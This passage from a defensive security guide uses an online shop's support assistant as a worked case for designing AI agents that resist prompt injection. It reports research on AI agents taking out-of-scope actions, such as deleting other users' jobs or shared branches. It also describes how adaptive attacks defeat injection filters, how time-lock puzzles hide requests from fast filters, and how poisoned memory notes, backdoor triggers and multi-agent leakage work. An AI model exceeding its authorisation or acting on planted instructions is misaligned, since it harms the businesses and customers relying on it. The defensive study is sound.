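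For most of the 12 defenses, the original developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.

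The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four stand-alone filters tested (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Stacking several filters did not solve the problem. Many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged more harmless text.

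This was a deliberately demanding test. The automated attacker had ample computing power and could see each filter's confidence score, which the shop would never show a customer. Nasr and colleagues tested whether anyone could break a defence at all, not how much work it took. Their percentages therefore don't predict how the shop's filter would do against the ten attacks that arrive on an ordinary day. They do show that a 95% catch rate on a fixed list doesn't measure how well a filter resists a determined attacker.

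Models themselves have become harder to attack since then. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, 50 independent tries would have a 22% chance of at least one success. Successes kept pace with attempts throughout the competition, which suggests that competitors were not running out of ideas. By autumn 2026, attacks from the same competition platform worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

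Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, an attacking model built by OpenAI, to train and test GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time in one set of scenarios. They still call robustness "far from solved". The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios, and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a broader test. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that estimate applies only to attacks like those tested.

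A stronger attacker succeeded more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents work together on each of 100 scenarios, with up to 320 queries to the target model. They switched off the filters outside Google's models, so the results for those models measure only the models' own resistance. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model they tested, the agents succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If every query had the same independent chance of success, 13% at 150 queries would imply about 26% at 320. The higher observed rate suggests that the agents were learning as they went, though 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

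The attacker's model made a large difference. The attacking agents behind those figures also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used three weaker Gemini models for the attack, Argon resisted almost every attempt within 150 queries. When Argon attacked three prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, it succeeded in 99% of scenarios. A defence that holds this year may therefore fail next year, even if the shop changes nothing, because attackers have a better model.

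The goals in this test were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not resist just by recognising danger. The shop has a similar problem, because an injected $45 refund looks much like any other refund. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small comparison with Google's outside defences switched on. A weaker attacking model, limited to 25 queries, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. They did not repeat the comparison with the defences off, so we can't tell from it how much the filters contributed.

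An average success rate can hide a weakness in one task. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li gave attacking models 15 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Between 0 and 1% succeeded in the first round, so a single-round test would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

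In a test similar to the shop's business, Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### A theorem about fast filters

Better training data can improve a filter, but for some models no fast filter will work at all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this for filters that read only the prompt and run much faster than the model they protect. Take any source G of harmless prompts, provided the prompts are varied enough. There is then a second source, G′, which runs about as fast as G, and a model M′ with two properties:

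1. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful output.
2. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but nobody can open without a long calculation. In the classic design, the calculation is a chain of squarings in which each step uses the previous result, so extra computers don't shorten it. Ball and colleagues hide a harmful request in such a puzzle, within a prompt that looks ordinary. M′ runs long enough to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter finishes too soon to do so.

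The speed condition is realistic, because running a filter as large as the model on every message would take a lot of compute. Ball and colleagues add that anyone with a trustworthy filter that powerful could use it in place of the model.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but it gives no failure rate for an ordinary filter in front of an ordinary model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that M′ may behave in a contrived way. M′ solves puzzles in its prompts and follows what it finds there, and there is no reason to expect the shop's assistant to do this. The theorem also does not cover filters that can read the model's internal state.

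Filters that read the model's answers have more information to work with. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for these filters that holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it applies to harm that is difficult to recognise from the answer. Where harm is easy to recognise, as when a reply contains a stranger's address, they note that an output filter is trivial to build. In practice, the paper means that nobody can promise that a fast filter on prompts will protect every possible model, which is a narrower claim than its title suggests.

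### Misuse by a system's own users

Filters have their best record against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the answer itself does the harm. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used one filter on prompts and another on answers. It refused 0.38% of real requests and added 23% to computing costs.

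*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 3.5% of the earlier design's computing overhead. It judges each answer together with the prompt, because an answer in coded language can look harmless by itself. A probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, checks all traffic with almost no extra computing and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

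Anthropic also had people try to break it with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. An answer counted as useful if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as an unprotected model's answer. No attack got useful answers to all eight questions. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, the best probe alone missed about 1.4%.

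One success in 198,000 attempts is too few to estimate a precise rate. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and 5 in 569,000 on an intermediate version with two filters in sequence. At the intermediate version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two, so we can't tell from this test whether the final version is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts using automated tools outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though it took them substantial effort.

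Even with these reservations, the results are much better than those for injection filters. At a flag rate of 0.05%, the shop would have five flagged messages a day instead of 109, but it can't expect that rate because its filtering task is harder. Anthropic's filters look for a few subjects that hardly any honest user asks about in dangerous detail. The shop's filter has to pick out illegitimate instructions in emails from people entitled to ask for a refund.

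A jailbreaker also needs the harmful material to appear in the answer, where a filter can catch it even after missing the request. Disguising the material can make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that broke up the request and obscured the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Someone seeking a wrongful refund does not have this problem, since the tool call looks the same as one for an honest refund.

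The provider can often limit the number of tries as well. Its users have accounts, so it can ban someone whose requests repeatedly trigger the filter, and that person then needs a new account to try again. The shop, however, has to accept email from strangers, and a fraudster can open another address in minutes.

Redesign is less useful against this kind of misuse. Privilege separation divides a system so that the part that reads untrusted content cannot take consequential actions. It can prevent a stranger's email from causing the system to move the shop's money. But if a user wants instructions for making a poison, the model does the harm by answering, which requires no tool that could be taken away. The provider can instead filter the exchange, train the model to refuse, or restrict who may use it.

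Anthropic combines these measures. Its *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic planned to block some legitimate security work until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people.

For the shop, the risk is that a customer gets the assistant to write something offensive and posts a screenshot. A filter on outgoing replies is a reasonable main control, because an occasional miss would cause the shop some embarrassment but little other harm.

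### What to enter in the risk assessment

In a risk assessment, the shop can assume that a filter makes successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out. Google DeepMind (2025) has the same aim when it trains its Gemini models to resist attacks, but concedes that "no model is completely immune". Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried, but still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

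The shop can use the catch rate measured on its own messages to estimate how many attacks copied from the internet will get through. At a 95% catch rate, if fraudsters send ten such attacks a day, about one gets through every two days. The shop should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get an attack past the filter. The filter therefore does not reduce the worst-case loss, which is the most damage the system's permissions and limits allow if an attacker fully controls the model. The first version of the assistant can open any order and email any address. A filter would make it less likely that a stranger obtains the shop's customer records in a given month, but a successful attack could still expose the same records.

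## Which risks call for a change of design?

To decide which risks a filter cannot cover, the shop can assume that every filter has failed and that the model does whatever an attacker wants, then work out what the system would still permit. If the shop could not tolerate the resulting loss, it must change the permissions or the flow of data.

Even if a filter catches 95% of known attacks, an attacker with 50 tries would probably get one through, and a successful attack can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that read like an office email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss attacks this well developed because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

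### Working out the worst-case loss

OpenAI looks for combinations of a source and a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The shop's sources are customers' emails, email attachments and checkout delivery notes. Its sinks are the reply tool and the refund tool. The shop can estimate the most it could lose through each sink by multiplying the largest single loss by the number of times its limits allow that loss.

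The harness allows 20 messages per sender a day and five model calls per message. If every call requests one refund of $200, a single email address can cost the shop up to

20 × 5 × $200 = $20,000 a day.

At the overall limit of 12,000 messages, the estimated loss is $12 million. The real loss would be lower, because the harness never refunds more than the customer paid for an order. If refunds go back to the card used for the order, much of the money would reach other customers instead of the attacker, but the shop would still lose it.

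Now suppose the harness allows refunds only on orders that belong to the verified sender. An attacker who has bought one $45 teapot can get back only $45 and has to place another order before trying again. The model is as easy to fool as before, but the most this attacker can take has fallen from $20,000 to $45. A daily limit on total refunds would cap what a group of attackers could take.

Customer records need a separate calculation. In the first version of the assistant, an attacker could use four calls to open four orders and the fifth to email out the details. One address could collect 80 orders a day this way, and attackers who used up the whole message limit could collect 48,000. Staff can sometimes reverse a payment, but they can't undo the disclosure of a customer's home address.

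Some risks don't call for a redesign. If an attacker gets a shop's assistant to give them a wrong delivery date, the shop loses almost nothing.

The owner should compare each worst-case loss with what the business can absorb, without first multiplying that loss by the filter's miss rate, because a determined attacker can keep trying to get past the filter.

A human clerk can also be dishonest or gullible, so one might object that this test would rule out clerks too. OpenAI draws a more useful conclusion from the same comparison and recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would have, and building those. For example, companies expect some customers to mislead their support staff, so they use software to limit the refunds a clerk can give.

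The assistant probably needs tighter limits than a clerk. A clerk might answer 100 emails a day, while the assistant answers 10,000, so an attacker can repeat a successful trick far more often. A clerk also has a reason to be careful, because they could lose their job. Willison (2025) makes a similar point about browser agents in *Prompt injection*. He says he would lend a trusted friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it.

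### The lethal trifecta

Developers have proposed quicker ways to spot dangerous designs than calculating every worst case. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

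The first version of the shop's assistant has the full trifecta, because it can open any order, reads strangers' emails and can write to any address. The shop needs the assistant to read and answer emails. Limiting replies to the address on the order wouldn't be enough, because the attacker may be a customer and would then receive the stolen data. The shop therefore has to restrict the assistant's access to private data. If the assistant can open only the verified sender's orders, an attacker who controls it can get only their own order details, which they already know.

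The shop still needs the limit on recipients, because an honest customer may forward a fraudster's PDF containing instructions to send the customer's details elsewhere. Willison warns that the ways to leak data are almost limitless and include loading an image or showing a link for someone to click, since a web address can carry the data. The harness should therefore also remove any images and links that the model has composed.

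Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated data theft of this kind. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They changed what the system could do instead of waiting for a model that would ignore the attacker's instructions.

However, the trifecta covers only data theft. Issuing a fraudulent refund doesn't require sending private information anywhere, so a company could avoid the trifecta in its design and still lose $20,000 a day to such refunds.

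### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to changes as well as messages. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (stored information, such as an account balance) or communicate externally.

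If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

The shop's assistant has all three properties. Removing any of them entirely would cost the shop much of what it built the assistant for:

| Property removed | What the assistant could still do | What the shop would lose |
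|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Handle mail from staff and vetted suppliers | Customer support |
| Sensitive systems and private data | Answer general questions about delivery and refunds | Order lookups and refunds |
| Unsupervised changes and messages | Draft replies and refunds for clerks to approve | Most of the time it saves |

Approving 10,000 drafts a day, at half a minute each, would take 83 hours of staff time daily. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, will be difficult to fit to the rule. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful.

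If the shop needs a property, it can narrow it instead of removing it. In a hypothetical example from Meta, a travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private information, but the user confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant visits only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. The shop could likewise send routine replies automatically, provided they go only to the verified sender and the assistant can see only that sender's orders. Clerks would then need to approve only the refunds.

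Willison liked the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system. He said an agent without it could change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as those inside a sandbox (an environment isolated from real systems). Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

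Ayzenberg's reply closes the gap, but developers must still judge which systems are sensitive. Suppose the shop builds an assistant that can't open any orders but can send $20 vouchers to apologise for late parcels. A developer who thinks only of private data would count two properties and approve the design. On Ayzenberg's reading, the assistant has a third property if losing vouchers would seriously hurt the shop. To find out whether it would, the developer has to do the same worst-case calculation as before, this time working out how many vouchers an attacker could obtain.

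Meta also warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. A design that follows the rule can still fail if the user approves a warning without reading it.

### Privileges that drop to the writer's level

David C recommends a simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The shop would never give a stranger direct access to its refund tool, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that access either.

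A customer is allowed to see their own orders and ask for a refund, but not to grant one. The assistant may therefore look up those orders and file a refund request while it reads the customer's email. The decision to pay must rest with something the email cannot influence, such as a clerk who checks the evidence independently or a fixed rule in the shop's software. Limiting the assistant to what the customer may do gives the developer more guidance than the Rule of Two, because it identifies which permissions to leave in place.

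The rule is harder to apply when the text has several authors. If a customer attaches a letter from a courier, the assistant reads words from both, and under the rule it should keep only the privileges that both have. The courier has no right to see the customer's other orders, so the assistant could no longer look them up, even to help the customer. The shop might allow the lookup anyway because replies go only to the customer, but that would be an exception to the rule, based on the worst-case loss.

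The system also has to identify who wrote the text. The sender's name on an email is easy to fake, so the shop has to rely on its login system.

### Harm without an attack

The same permissions can cause a loss even when nobody has attacked the system. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to the company's devices. A user asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might later need. The user is outside the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion.

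In the agencies' example, published in May 2026, the user is a malicious insider, but the request looks innocuous. A colleague who wanted to free disk space might write the same words. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish between them, and even if the insider were blocked, the colleague could still get the logs deleted. The company has to change what the agent can delete and whose requests it can carry out. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

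An agent can also misread an honest request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked it to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

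The shop's customers also make ambiguous requests. If a customer with two open orders asks the assistant to "refund my order", the assistant may refund the wrong one, and that refund will still pass every rule about amounts and ownership. The shop could have the software list both orders and require the customer to choose one before issuing a refund.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) and related work treat such cases as failures of authorisation, because users rarely list everything an agent must not do. The first paper defines overeager behaviour as an out-of-scope action on a task the agent could have completed within its scope. *SNARE* (2026) searched for this behaviour in 10,000 runs and found it in 19.51% of benign tasks. Its scenarios were designed to provoke the behaviour, so everyday rates are probably lower.

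Clearer instructions help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do. Without that statement, the rate was 17.1%. The shop should therefore write the assistant's limits into its prompt, which takes little effort. But the review suggests that the agent was following the stated scope rather than working out its limits from the task. A written instruction covers only the limits its writer thought of, and the model can still get those wrong.

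A filter on the agent's actions also lets some unauthorised ones through. Anthropic's filter, which judges whether the user has authorised an action, missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. The miss rate was 11% in newer results that Willison discussed in August 2026. If a single wrong deletion would be unacceptable, the agent should not have permission to delete that data.

### Permissions broader than the task

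Organisations often grant excessive permissions for convenience. ASD's ACSC describes a purchasing agent that an organisation connects to its finance systems, email and contracts so that staff don't have to keep granting access. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's identity.

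Checking prompts doesn't help much when a system has excess permissions, because it has them whatever the prompt contains. An attack, a misunderstanding or a faulty tool can lead the system to misuse them. The organisation has to reduce the permissions. For example, a purchasing agent that drafts contracts shouldn't also be able to approve payments.

A small experiment by Goel illustrates the difference. Goel gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools and ran each scenario ten times with and without a defence. In one scenario, the agent needed only to read and write files but used a more powerful command-line tool in four of the ten runs. When Goel restricted it to an approved list of tools, it never used the command-line tool, but it completed one fewer task. In another scenario, the agent exposed credentials stored in its environment in every run, but in none after Goel removed them. Filtering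 content for injected instructions was less effective, reducing unsafe runs from nine in ten to five in ten.

These scenarios presented different problems, so the figures don't compare the defences on equal terms. Zero failures in ten runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. But removing the credentials stops the agent from leaking them regardless of sample size, because it no longer has them.

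Access to other customers' data is a special case of excessive permission. A sender might ask for the delivery address on an order and give a real order number. The message doesn't show whether the order is theirs, so even a filter that interpreted it perfectly couldn't determine whether to allow the request. Goel describes the same problem in companies where an assistant uses the company's own credentials and fetches documents that the employee has no right to open. The assistant needs to make each request with the authority of the person it is serving, as the shop's restricted lookup tool does.

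### Poisoned memory

The shop's assistant keeps no memory between conversations. If the shop added memory so that customers didn't have to repeat themselves, an attacker could plant an instruction in one conversation for the assistant to act on in a later one.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an invented case at a helpdesk. A customer reports a missing refund and attaches a receipt with tiny text telling the agent to remember that one user's large refunds need no verification. The agent answers normally and saves the instruction in its notes. Six weeks later, it retrieves the note while handling another request and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. In the logs, the two interactions look like a routine complaint and a routine refund.

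A filter on the second customer message would detect nothing wrong, because the harmful instruction comes from the agent's own notes. A filter on the first message has one chance to catch the instruction, and if it misses, the note can do damage for as long as it remains. In one 2025 experiment that Chu cites, attackers who could only send queries planted memory entries 98.2% of the time. That figure covers only the planting, and the agent would still have to retrieve the entry and act on it for the attack to work.

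The shop has to change what the assistant can write to memory and what the notes can affect. Notes from one customer's conversation should never appear in another's, and no note should count as permission to pay. The harness's $200 limit would already stop the $2,000 refund, whatever the notes contained, but it would not stop a series of refunds within the limit.

Memory also complicates the Rule of Two. A new session starts with an empty context, but then the assistant loads its notes. If an earlier session wrote those notes after reading a stranger's email, the new session is still processing untrustworthy input.

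### Compromised tools and models

Suppose the shop buys a parcel-tracking tool from another company, and an attacker takes over that company's software. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a compromised tool can return results that contain instructions for the model, and that its code can also do harm directly.

Checking customers' emails does nothing about either, since the tool's results arrive after that check. A second filter could examine the results, but it would not detect what the tool's code does with its credentials and network access. The harness can't stop those actions either if the tool acts without waiting for the model to call it. The shop has to limit the tool's own access, for example by sending it only the tracking number and denying it access to the order database. ASD's ACSC also recommends an approved list of tools and versions, because attackers publish malicious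 tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

Chu attributes all the survey's documented attacks on agents' tool use to software that puts tool results into the model's context without marking how much to trust them. Chu classified the papers alone, so another researcher might have sorted some of them differently. Marking the results isn't enough if only the model reads the mark, since adaptive attackers can beat that kind of defence. Ordinary software has to act on the mark, for instance by refusing a refund whose amount came from the tracking tool.

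The model could be compromised before the shop uses it. Chu summarises experiments in which researchers trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the date, and later safety training did not remove this behaviour. A prompt containing the trigger can look ordinary, and testing will miss the problem if the trigger never comes up. The shop can choose its supplier carefully, but it can't inspect the model well enough to rule out a hidden trigger. The worst-case calculation already covers this risk, because it assumes that the model is doing what an attacker wants, whatever the cause.

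### Permission that is out of date

A permission can be correct when the software checks it but wrong by the time the agent uses it. The hypothetical support agent that ASD's ACSC describes had this weakness because it relied on stored decisions that nobody had rechecked. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authority for every request, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

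Even a system that checks every request can fail if it checks too early. Suppose a customer with a broken $45 teapot sends the same complaint twice, and the shop processes both emails at once. Each process checks the order, finds that $45 remains to refund, and pays it. Both emails are honest and both refunds passed the check, but the shop has paid $90. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. To fix it, the database must check the balance and record the refund in a single step, so that no balance remains when the second request is checked.

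## How do the redesigns work, and what do they cost?

Checking a refund balance and recording the payment in one database step is a deterministic control. Several other deterministic controls suit almost any agent and have little downside. Designs that keep untrusted text away from the model that takes actions give stronger protection, but the agent usually completes fewer tasks.

### Controls for any agent

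An agent should never have more access than the person it serves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from that person's permissions and cutting them to what the task needs. For a customer service chatbot, it suggests asking for the customer's credentials when the model tries to act, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. In the shop, the harness should attach the verified customer's identity to every tool call. If the model supplied the identity, an attacker who controlled the model could name any customer.

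The harness then authorises each call separately. For a lookup, it checks that the order belongs to the verified customer. For a refund, it also checks the remaining balance, and for a reply, it checks the recipient.

Telling the model to ask permission is a poor substitute. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before any dangerous action, and had each judge 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attempts to get around the rule. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, so an attentive person reviewing those requests would have improved these figures. But the models were also inconsistent, and the five verdicts on a case agreed only 49 to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

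A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever it attempts. Instead of the "find" command, which searches for files but can also run code on them, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would give an agent a tool that only searches. The shop's assistant has no command line, but the software that opens customers' PDFs should run in a sandbox without network access or a connection to the order database. A malicious PDF that exploited a bug in that software could then steal little data.

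Outbound limits restrict where data can go. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes letting an assistant show only links that match an approved list of address patterns. The list must leave out any site whose logs an attacker could read. When the shop wants to include a tracking link, the harness can build it from the order record.

Developers don't have to write all of this themselves. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a freely available harness in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them, with permission settings, confirmation, sandboxing and a log. They claim no formal safety guarantee, and the protection still depends on the policies developers set.

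### Six patterns

Even with these controls, the model still reads a stranger's email and can act within the customer's permissions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose six patterns for agents that have to read such text. Their principle is that untrusted content must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

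| What untrusted text can still influence | Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of action, within fixed limits | Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several predefined actions and never sees the results. |
| | Context minimisation | The request determines a query, and software deletes the request before the model writes its answer. |
| | Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another component acts on the collected answers. |
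| The arguments of an action | Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. |
| | Code-then-execute | The model writes the plan as a program, which can pass untrusted text to other models that have no tools. |
| Only the text of a reply, if the design allows the text nowhere else | Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text. A second model reads the text and has no tools. |

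Suppose a manager asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a colleague. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing that colleague. An attacker who plants instructions in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but can't change the recipient or add a second email. In a map-reduce system that collects invoices, an attacker can get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could achieve the same thing by sending a fake invoice.

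Making the plan first protects the manager because the request comes from someone the assistant can trust. In the shop, however, the customer's email is both the request and the untrusted content. If the planning model reads an email from an attacker, the attacker can influence the plan.

For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation. The shop could offer a list of actions that are safe for any verified customer, such as sending a link to their latest order, explaining the returns policy or opening a refund request. An attacker could only trigger actions that the customer could have requested anyway. But the list won't cover every honest request, so staff would have to answer the rest.

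### One email through a dual-model assistant

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, can handle more varied messages. It has a privileged model that can use tools, a quarantined model that reads untrusted text, and ordinary software, called the controller, that passes information between them.

Suppose a customer writes about a cracked $45 teapot and attaches a PDF receipt. Unknown to the customer, the PDF contains hidden instructions to refund $200 and email out other people's orders. A dual-model version of the assistant could work like this:

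1. The login system identifies the customer. The controller stores the email as $EMAIL and the receipt's text as $RECEIPT, and tells the privileged model only that a verified customer has written.
2. The privileged model requests a category for $EMAIL. The quarantined model reads the email and chooses "damaged item" from a list of five. The controller checks that the answer is on the list before passing it on.
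3. The privileged model looks up the customer's orders. It receives their numbers, dates and totals, while the controller keeps the delivery notes in another variable because customers typed them.
4. The privileged model requests the order that matches $EMAIL and $RECEIPT. The quarantined model now reads the hidden instructions and may follow them, but the controller accepts only one of this customer's order numbers as an answer.
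5. The privileged model requests a draft reply. The quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it as $REPLY without showing it to the privileged model.
6. The privileged model files a refund request for the order and sends $REPLY to the verified address. The harness authorises both calls, takes the refund amount from the database and strips links and images from the reply. A clerk decides whether to pay.

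The attack fails even if the quarantined model follows the attacker's instructions completely, because that model has no tools, has never received another customer's data, and can't pass free text to the privileged model. It could still pick the wrong category or order. It could also write a harmful reply, perhaps one telling the customer to call a fraudster's number, and the customer would receive it from the shop's own address.

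This version makes eight model calls, five to the privileged model and three to the quarantined one. The shop would have to raise its limit from five calls per message to eight, increasing the maximum daily cost from $7,200 to $11,520. But the steps hardly vary between complaints, so a developer could write them as ordinary code and remove the privileged model, leaving three calls.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model can undo the protection, and developers could make that mistake every time they add a feature.

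### CaMeL, step by step

The dual-model pattern also has a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2025. Suppose a clerk asks an assistant to find the claims address in a courier's latest email and send a claim there. The quarantined model extracts the address. If the email contains an injection, that model may return an attacker's address instead. The privileged model, which never sees the address, will then send the claim as the clerk asked, but to the attacker.

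Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to check the arguments as well. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a similar example. CaMeL would handle the clerk's request as follows.

First, the privileged model writes a short program from the request alone, before anything has fetched the email:

```
message = get_latest_email(sender="courier")
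address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the claims address", message)
send_email(recipient=address, body="Claim for a broken teapot")
```

Second, a custom interpreter runs the program line by line. The program is written in a restricted version of Python, so the interpreter can track every value from one line to the next.

Third, the interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. The courier's email comes from outside, so "message" is untrusted. The interpreter derived "address" from "message", so "address" is untrusted too.

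Fourth, the interpreter applies a policy before each tool call. Here the policy might allow emails to addresses on the shop's list of couriers and require the clerk's approval for any other address.

The program prevents an injection from adding actions, and the policies catch dangerous arguments. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that this burdens users.

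The protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without extra policies. They asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outside address.

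The remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% doesn't mean that protecting each agent separately is nearly enough, because an attack built to exploit the gap this leaves did succeed.

### Labels and simple data types

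CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, which is difficult when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, and tracks labels as it goes.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. Anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. Anything that combines two confidential sources is open only to people who may read both. If an order record is open to the customer and staff, and a courier's damage report to the courier and staff, a message that draws on both has the readers

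{customer, staff} ∩ {courier, staff} = {staff}.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. Under one policy, a consequential action goes ahead only if the decision to call the tool and all the arguments are trusted. Under another, a message goes out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in a message's body but not in its recipient field.

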